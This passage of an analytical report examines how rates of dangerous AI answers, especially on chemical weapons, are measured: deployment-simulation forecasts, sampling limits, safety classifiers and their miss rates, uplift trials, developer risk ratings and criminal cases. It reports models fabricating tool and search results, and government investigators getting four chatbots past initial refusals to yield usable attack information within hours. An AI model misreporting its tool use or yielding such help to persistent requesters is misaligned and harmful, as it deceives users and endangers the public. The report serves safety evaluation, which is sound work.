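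Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Three of the four models had a predecessor in the data, which gave 60 forecasts. The predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

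The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 320 of every 100,000 replies and reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in about five. GPT-5.2's rates were broadly similar. Calculated from the paper's table, GPT-5.4's actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

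The simulation did not beat the simple assumption that every rate stays the same, contrary to the main hypothesis the researchers had registered before looking at the results. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Developers most need to hear about these large changes, although they can't know before release which behaviours will change this much.

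The other comparison was with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. This test covers only nine kinds of forbidden content, which had 13 large changes across the three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the existing test predicted seven (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses were for extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. A test using prompts about chemical weapons would have the same problem if every model scored perfectly.

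The team registered one set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a second set after the release, before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either comparison. The second beat the existing test, but the result weakened to p = 0.047 after the team corrected an error it found while analysing the outcomes.

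The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

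The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would produce the same rates as real use. The rates often differed, so much of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But a replay of hazardous requests would also have to reproduce the live service's filters exactly, because a small mismatch could greatly change the rate of dangerous answers.

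Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in service. For the typical behaviour, they varied more between weeks than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A rate measured in the weeks after a release may therefore not hold for long.

### Why this doesn't settle the chemistry question

None of the 20 behaviours is specifically about weapons or illicit chemistry. Helping someone make a chemical weapon would presumably count as violent wrongdoing, which covers help with violent harm and related crimes. Help with making an illegal drug would probably count as non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues don't report what share of either category involves chemistry.

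If the judge recognises dangerous chemical answers, the combined rate of the two categories is an upper limit on how common those answers were in the traffic studied. For GPT-5.4, that rate was about 27 in 100,000. On a service with three billion messages a day, as in the earlier example, this limit would allow about 800,000 such answers a day. The true number is surely far lower, because both categories cover many other crimes, but we can't tell from these data how much lower.

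A separate category for chemistry would not have helped much, because the samples are too small. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The earlier models in the study each contributed about 200,000 conversations. The table shows what a sample of that size would contain at different prevalences, again assuming a service with three billion messages a day.

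| Prevalence | Expected cases in 200,000 replies | Chance of at least one | Cases per day on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 63% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 300 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 3 |

A behaviour could therefore occur thousands of times a day and still be too rare for the method to measure. OpenAI similarly notes that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

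The requests may also be too rare for Deployment Simulation to sample. If users request a hazardous synthesis in one message per million, a sample of 200,000 messages has an 18% chance of containing at least one such request. In the other 82% of cases, a model that answers every such request would get the same result as a model that refuses them all.

The audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour is even less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assume that it will find any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They can be confident that a behaviour will appear that often only if it occurs in at least one in 35,000 replies. The audit also covered only new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, not new kinds of forbidden content.

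The sample also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes enterprise customers, programs that use the API, the coding product Codex, employees, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Enterprise customers probably send few requests for nerve agents. But someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing, and someone who wants to make 10,000 attempts would find the API easiest. The omissions could therefore bias the rate for dangerous chemistry in either direction.

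The replay also covers only a single reply. A person whose request fails may reword it several times, and each new message depends on the model's last reply. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they studied much more common behaviours, where persistence probably matters less.

Williams and colleagues suggest a remedy for the problem of small samples, which is to choose more of the conversations where a failure is likely and then correct for having done so. For chemistry, a company could search $N$ stored messages for hazardous requests, find $N_h$ of them, and replay each one $k$ times. If $d$ of the replies are dangerous, the estimated prevalence is

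$$\hat P=\frac{N_h}{N}\times\frac{d}{k\,N_h}$$

The prevalence of dangerous replies can be estimated by multiplying the share of messages that are hazardous requests by the compliance rate on those requests. Suppose the company searches a billion messages, finds 1,000 such requests, and generates 100 new replies to each. If ten of those 100,000 replies are dangerous, the estimated prevalence is one in a million times one in 10,000, or one in ten billion. That is 50,000 times smaller than the method's current limit of one in 200,000, and the company would generate half as many replies as it would for a sample of 200,000.

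This estimate would leave out every request the search missed. It would also depend heavily on a few requests if the model answers some far more readily than others. To forecast worse requests than those on record, a developer would need extreme-value methods. But the search would at least give the company a lower limit for the share of messages that ask for hazardous syntheses, and laboratory tests can't measure that share.

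### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so the team tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, contributed by people who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models generate a new final reply for each.

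The forecasts were less accurate than those from private records but still useful. In the main paper, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extend the test to five OpenAI models. The WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The largest errors were for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

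Sheahan and Carroll's list of 19 behaviours includes "bio risk", which isn't in the main paper's list, but nothing on chemistry. OpenAI often groups biological and chemical risks together, so the category may include some chemistry, though the post doesn't define it. They calculate that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of replies, or one in 33,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.

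Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, using GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This might mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence. If so, a good ranking is little reassurance about chemical weapons.

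WildChat could still help estimate the share of messages that are hazardous requests. If a careful search of all one million conversations found no request for a chemical weapon, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations containing one would be about three in a million. That would rule out the upper part of the earlier range of one in ten million to one in 100,000. But the bound would apply only to people like WildChat's users, who knew that strangers would read what they wrote. Someone who wanted a nerve agent would have good reason not to ask there, and Sheahan and Carroll expected that such conversations might underrepresent sensitive uses.

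### Filters on live traffic

Filters avoid the problem of small samples because they examine all the traffic on a service rather than a random sample. A company that runs one can therefore detect events far rarer than one in 200,000. What outsiders can learn depends on which figures the company publishes.

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an automated test in which attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with their first version. If the model behaved the same way in both conditions, the classifiers missed about one in 20 of the attacks that got past the model. On real traffic from Claude's free and Pro users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage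 points, which was not statistically significant.

The second version works in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute, reads the model's internal activations on all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or about one in 2,000. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model. An attack that got detailed answers to only some of the questions would not have met this standard, but a person who already knows most of a procedure may need only one answer.

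The 0.05% refusal rate is mainly useful for measuring how often the filter inconveniences ordinary users. If one message in a million is a hazardous request, as before, and the refusal rate is per message, the filter would refuse 500 messages in every million, of which at most one would be hazardous. If hazardous requests became ten times as common and the filter caught them all, the refusal rate would rise only to about 0.051%, a change an outsider couldn't detect.

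OpenAI uses a similar design. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and passes anything relevant to a second model, which classifies the reply by type of threat, if any, and blocks the most dangerous types. Under its safety policy, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the previous family of models the same rating.

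The second stage, like a second judge, removes many of the first stage's false alarms if the two make different mistakes, but it can't catch dangerous answers that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of dangerous answers and the second catches 90% of the ones passed to it, the two together catch about 86%.

OpenAI tests Astra's filter on difficult examples that experts and employees have checked. Some are borderline cases from real traffic, some come from the company's investigators, and others are artificial. OpenAI reports that the second-stage model performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. The filter's miss rate on these examples could be higher than on real traffic, since the examples are deliberately hard. It could also be lower, because somebody had to notice each example taken from real traffic, and the requests that matter most may be ones nobody has noticed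 yet.

Chemistry also gets less attention than biology in the system card. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological capability tests and uses them as indicators for the combined category. The card's table of refusal rates is also about biology. Astra gave a safe reply to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of those with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. These results may not apply to chemistry, because a model can be much stricter in one field than in the other, as GPT-4o was in the Shanghai tests.

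None of these figures from OpenAI and Anthropic measures how often models give dangerous chemical answers. Deployment Simulation has no category for such answers, and Anthropic's rates count refusals, probably nearly all of them of harmless messages. The safeguards chapter of Astra's system card doesn't state how many conversations the biological and chemical filter blocks, how many of those blocks are correct, or how many involve chemistry. The filter tests in xAI's model cards use a private set of prompts, not real traffic.

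### What a count of blocked answers shows about the missed ones

Suppose that a company did publish such a count, after chemists had removed the false alarms. If the filter catches a share $s$ of dangerous answers and the company confirms $D$ catches, the number it misses is about

$$D\times\frac{1-s}{s}$$

With 100 confirmed catches, the filter has missed about 11 dangerous answers if it catches 90% of dangerous answers, 100 if it catches half, and 900 if it catches 10%. Users never receive the answers that the filter blocks in time, so the missed ones determine the prevalence of dangerous answers that reach people. If a company publishes only $D$, readers can't tell how many dangerous answers the filter missed.

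A change in the count is also hard to interpret. The count could double because twice as many people asked for dangerous help, because the new model refuses less often and so there is more for the filter to catch, or because the filter has improved. OpenAI trains and tunes some of its classifiers separately for each model, so even its own counts for two models may not be comparable.

Companies can estimate the number of missed cases by using two methods of detection and checking how often they find the same ones. Ecologists count animals in this way. If there are $D_0$ dangerous answers in total and two independent methods find shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ of them, the methods find $n_1=D_0s_1$ and $n_2=D_0s_2$ answers, and both find $m=D_0s_1s_2$ of the same ones. Therefore

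$$\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{D_0s_1\times D_0s_2}{D_0s_1s_2}=D_0$$

For example, if a filter finds 80 dangerous answers, human investigators find 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 90, so about ten are missing from both.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the two methods find dangerous answers independently. If the investigators mostly examine accounts that the filter has already flagged, the two methods will find too many of the same answers, and the estimate will be too low. If there are another 900 dangerous answers in a form that neither method can recognise, the estimate will still be 100. A random sample of the remaining traffic could in principle reveal them, but they are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous.

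Counts of closed accounts have similar limits. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, first automatically and then sometimes by hand. It may then add monitoring or restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI is less worried about one dangerous reply getting past a single safeguard because it expects an attacker to need repeated help over many steps. This makes it particularly important to notice persistent users quickly.

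The number of accounts closed does not measure how quickly the company catches misuse. A thousand closures could mean that it caught nearly everyone after a few attempts, or that it caught one person in ten after they had already received what they wanted. A single API account may also serve thousands of people. OpenAI can act against one of them if the customer attaches an identifier to each user's requests, but the card doesn't describe this as compulsory.

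A company could directly measure how quickly it closes accounts by having authorised testers send hazardous requests from ordinary-looking accounts until it closes them. If these accounts last for 100 failed attempts on average, the chance of closure after each failure is about 1%, the figure assumed in the earlier example of closed accounts. The company could also report how many of the accounts it closed in real use had already received a dangerous answer that its reviewers could recognise.

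## From a dangerous answer to real harm: trials, expert assessments and cases

A dangerous answer that gets past every filter can hurt people only if someone acts on it. In the earlier formula for expected harm, the factor $C$ is the chance that the answer changes the outcome. The evidence on $C$ comes from trials with volunteers, developers' risk ratings and criminal cases, and little of it concerns chemical weapons.

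### What else an attack needs

Besides knowing how to make a toxic substance, an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of the substance, prepare it for release, release it in the right place, and avoid injury and arrest throughout. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, grades attack plans on roughly these stages.

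If stage $k$ succeeds with probability $q_k$ once the earlier stages have succeeded, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

$$P=q_1\,q_2\cdots q_m$$

A model that helps with only one stage can at best raise that stage's $q_k$ to 1, which multiplies $P$ by $1/q_k$. If there are five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, and perfect help with production raises this to only 6%. But if production has a 5% chance of success and each of the other stages has an 80% chance, perfect help with production raises the attempt's chance of success from 2% to 41%. People who disagree about whether information is the bottleneck are in effect disagreeing about how small $q_k$ is for the stages that depend on knowledge.

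A model can also help a little with every stage. Raising the chance of success at each of the five stages from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance of success from 3.1% to 7.8%, which is more than perfect help with any single stage would achieve.

Historically, chemical plotters seem to release something toxic often but rarely hurt many people. The Amazon study cites a database of 387 chemical plots by non-state actors who apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used the agent in 214 cases (55%), and 11 plots (3%) caused 100 or more casualties. The 55% is probably too high, because abandoned plans, unlike attacks, usually go unnoticed. The 3% is a poor guide to the success rate of people who want mass casualties, because many of the plotters may have aimed to hurt fewer people.

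The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass casualties, and it had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant. Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The toll would probably have been much higher with a purer agent and a less crude method of release, so even a group with expert knowledge lost much of the attack's potential effect in production and release.

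### A trial of planning

The Amazon study also appears to be the only public uplift trial with separate results for chemistry. It lists ten earlier studies for comparison. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and one combined the CBRN fields.

The 137 participants in the chemistry part had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not completed a chemistry degree. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. On the first day, 45 of them wrote a plan with help from an unreleased frontier model, and 92 wrote one with only an ordinary search engine. On the second day, 45 of the 92 revised their plans with the model's help.

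Technical and operational experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The table gives results for all four fields. Each likelihood is the lower of the two expert panels' averages for plans written or revised with the model.

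| Field | Instruction rated expert level or better | Likelihood of releasing the weapon | Likelihood of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (delivery of material) | not assessed | No |

The chemistry result illustrates that an answer can be specific without being useful. Experts rated the model's chemistry instruction highest of the four fields, but the model did not significantly improve the technical quality of the plans. Participants without the model presumably found much of the same information by searching.

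The model appeared to help with the operational side of revised chemistry plans, such as avoiding detection, though not enough to meet the criterion. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so four more hours of work alone might have produced the same improvement.

The criterion also makes a finding of no uplift easier to reach, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would pass. With 45 plans in the treatment group and a correction for testing many measures at once, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scenario specified the agent and the target, so the trial couldn't show whether a model helps people choose them.

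Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the experts' estimates of success look doubtful. The technical panel gave the same average likelihood, 11%, for releasing the weapon and for causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every release would hurt at least 100 people. Only about 5% of releases in the historical database hurt that many. Some of the difference is reasonable because the scenario was a crowded event, but the experts may also have underestimated how much can go wrong during a release.

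### A trial in a real laboratory

No public trial seems to have tested whether models help people carry out hazardous chemistry, or a harmless substitute for it, in a laboratory. The most similar trial was in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

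Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The trial had too few successes to measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

Other measures favoured the models slightly. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models are therefore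 unlikely to have a large effect on this kind of work, but a modest effect is quite plausible.

The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the view that much laboratory skill is physical and hard to learn from text. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also treats skill as one of the main barriers for novices, although its pilot had only ten participants.

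Tests done on a computer have produced very different results from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds. The accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The results differ partly because a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the experiment after finding the right answer.

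The result of Hong and colleagues is weak evidence about chemistry, because keeping cells alive and uncontaminated for weeks requires different skills from running a reaction. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a chemical attacker would have to find or build, and mistakes in the trial did not poison anyone. These differences suggest that a novice would find making a chemical weapon harder than the trial's tasks, with or without a model.

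But the trial may understate how much a model would help with a chemical weapon, and this difference may matter more. The tasks were standard laboratory work, so people without models had plenty of excellent tutorials online. Someone attempting a chemical weapon would find fewer good ones. The models tested also date from mid-2025, before GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and most of the others in SynthRefusal.

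### What the developers' ratings rest on

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, became the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give novices meaningful help, and that it chose the rating as a precaution. Fortune (2025) nevertheless took the rating as a finding that the model could give such help. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gave that model's reasoning version the same rating.

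The rating formally includes chemistry but is based mainly on biology. The system card describes the threshold in terms of severe biological harm, and the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists outside biology testing by SecureBio. OpenAI's later assessment of GPT-6 Astra also relied mainly on biology.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's policy, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing types of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded it in 2026. A model now reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The earlier wording was about helping moderately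 resourced teams with expert support, which sounds easier to reach, but Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

In 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities, attempted about a third of the warfare-agent requests in SynthRefusal. A rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so it doesn't measure how much dangerous help users actually get.

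Anthropic's published tests also focus mainly on biology. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists trials on acquiring biological weapons, several virology tests and a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, but no test specifically about chemistry. According to the comparison in the Amazon study, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group in Anthropic's uplift trial, which had only eight to ten people in each condition. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's decision on CB-2 for that later model depended largely on tests run by people, which are slow to repeat. The newest automated test that the review identified is about designing RNA sequences.

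Smaller developers show the same imbalance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with human participants for biological weapons but relies on a multiple-choice test for chemical weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) goes somewhat further by adding a set of chemical images, with correct answers to the safe questions and rules for when the model should refuse.

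A biological test is a poor substitute for a chemical one. In the Amazon study, experts rated the same model's instruction far more highly in chemistry than in biology. A company that tested only biology could have concluded that the model was mediocre at teaching weapons science. Conversely, if a model's strength in virology triggers a combined rating, people could wrongly assume that it is equally capable in chemistry.

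The precautionary ratings are still defensible. The Amazon study cites the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, for the "evidence dilemma" policymakers face: acting early may lead to unnecessary measures, but waiting for firm evidence may mean waiting until there is an attack. Treating a model as High commits a company to stronger safeguards without requiring it to prove that the danger is real, so it is a mistake for others to cite the rating as proof.

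### Investigators posing as attackers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators tested two of them with a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests at first, but each gave usable information within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

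Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators showed the instructions for an explosive device to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that it would detonate. This is better evidence of correctness than almost any refusal test offers. The investigation also shows that a refusal rate may mean little against someone who keeps trying. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

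The test does not measure uplift. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, so a novice working alone might have done worse. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these additions from ChatGPT's contributions. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the answers with GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

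### Cases

Suspects in several cases consulted a chatbot about explosives or poisons. In January 2025, a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and slightly injuring seven people. The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect's Use of ChatGPT* reports that police said he had used ChatGPT to research materials and tactics. OpenAI responded that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against illegal activity, which suggests that ChatGPT answered at least some of his questions. The device consisted of fuel and fireworks, so he could very likely have built it without a model, though the answers may have saved him time.

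The explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 was far deadlier. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that the Al Qaeda-aligned group responsible had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. This shows that the group intended to learn from the model, but not that it learned anything new or that the attack would have failed without ChatGPT.

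An alleged poisoning in North Carolina is the case closest to chemical help. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, and that he found a written list of substances with ways to give them and their likely effects. Quinn reports in *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him* that prosecutors described "extensive research and planning" but dropped the charges for lack of physical evidence. No court has found that anyone was poisoned. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police. If the allegations are true, the model answered at length, and some of what it wrote may have been new to her. The lawsuit also alleges that the model reinforced her fears about her husband, an influence that counting synthesis procedures would not detect.

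Armed groups also use chatbots. The researcher Antonia Jülich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, they described using chatbots to plan attacks and to make explosives more powerful. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* quotes one former commander as saying that the chatbot explained how to build a bomb when asked. These interviews are the strongest sign that models' answers have been useful to attackers, because the users thought they were. But former members may exaggerate, and a group with years of experience in making bombs had other ways to learn. The group's use of the models remained limited to conventional attacks, although some interviewees said that it had considered mass-casualty weapons in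 the past.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. This count can't be turned into a rate because we don't know how many people asked for dangerous help, how many got it, or how many gave up after a refusal. Cases become public mostly because police have identified a suspect and searched their devices. Such searches have become common, as *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes, so the number of known cases would rise even if misuse did not.

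Chatbot use is also so widespread that many attackers would have a chat history by coincidence. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, about a ninth of the world's population. Even if attackers were no more likely than anyone else to use it, about one in nine would have been a user, and more in richer countries. A relevant question in the history is stronger evidence than use alone, but people now ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine.

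### Whether information is the bottleneck

People who worry about a single answer can point out that harm from chemical attacks is concentrated in a few events. If one plot in 35 causes 100 or more casualties, as in the historical database, preventing that one may be worth more than preventing all the others. Someone may also have the motive, money and practical skill for an attack but lack one piece of knowledge. One correct answer could be decisive for that person, and a developer cannot distinguish them from everyone else who asks.

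The opposing view is that such people are very rare, because the knowledge is usually the easy part. The GAO's director for the investigation made a similar point, telling Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for you. More than half of the recorded plots led to the use of an agent, most of them probably without help from a language model. The novices in the Amazon study wrote technically similar plans with and without the model, and those in the laboratory trial mostly failed either way.

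The two sides are partly talking about different crimes. Poisoning one person takes little material or equipment, so knowing what to use may be a large part of the difficulty. An attack meant to hurt hundreds depends much more on production and delivery. A model could therefore matter more for small crimes than for the catastrophes that the safety frameworks describe.

The Amazon study and Anthropic's assessments also differ on whom a model could help to cause harm. The Amazon study excluded anyone with a chemistry degree because such people "already possess sufficient knowledge" to plan an attack. Anthropic, by contrast, judged that Claude Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time and that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers. A chemistry graduate who knows how to run a reaction but has never worked with anything like a weapon may gain more from a model than either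 a novice or a specialist, because they can put a good answer into practice and recognise some bad ones. The trials with novices provide almost no evidence about this group, which seems the most important to test next. Researchers could do so safely with a difficult but harmless synthesis.

### Help made of harmless answers

The rates discussed so far count dangerous answers one at a time. If a person gets what they need from ten ordinary questions, and a judge correctly labels each answer harmless, the measured compliance rate and prevalence are both zero. The trials avoid this problem by grading the finished plan or experiment, regardless of which answers contributed to it.

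The clearest real example is a gun attack that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes months of conversations about firearms in which ChatGPT helped the attacker with technical problems, and many of its answers would have looked routine on their own. The attacker also discussed homemade explosives with ChatGPT but did not use them in the attack.

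A chemist's questions about solvents, ventilation or suppliers can look just as routine. To notice a dangerous combination, a company has to examine everything a person has asked, including from other accounts. OpenAI closed one of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's accounts eight months before the shooting but found the second only after police had identified the attacker.
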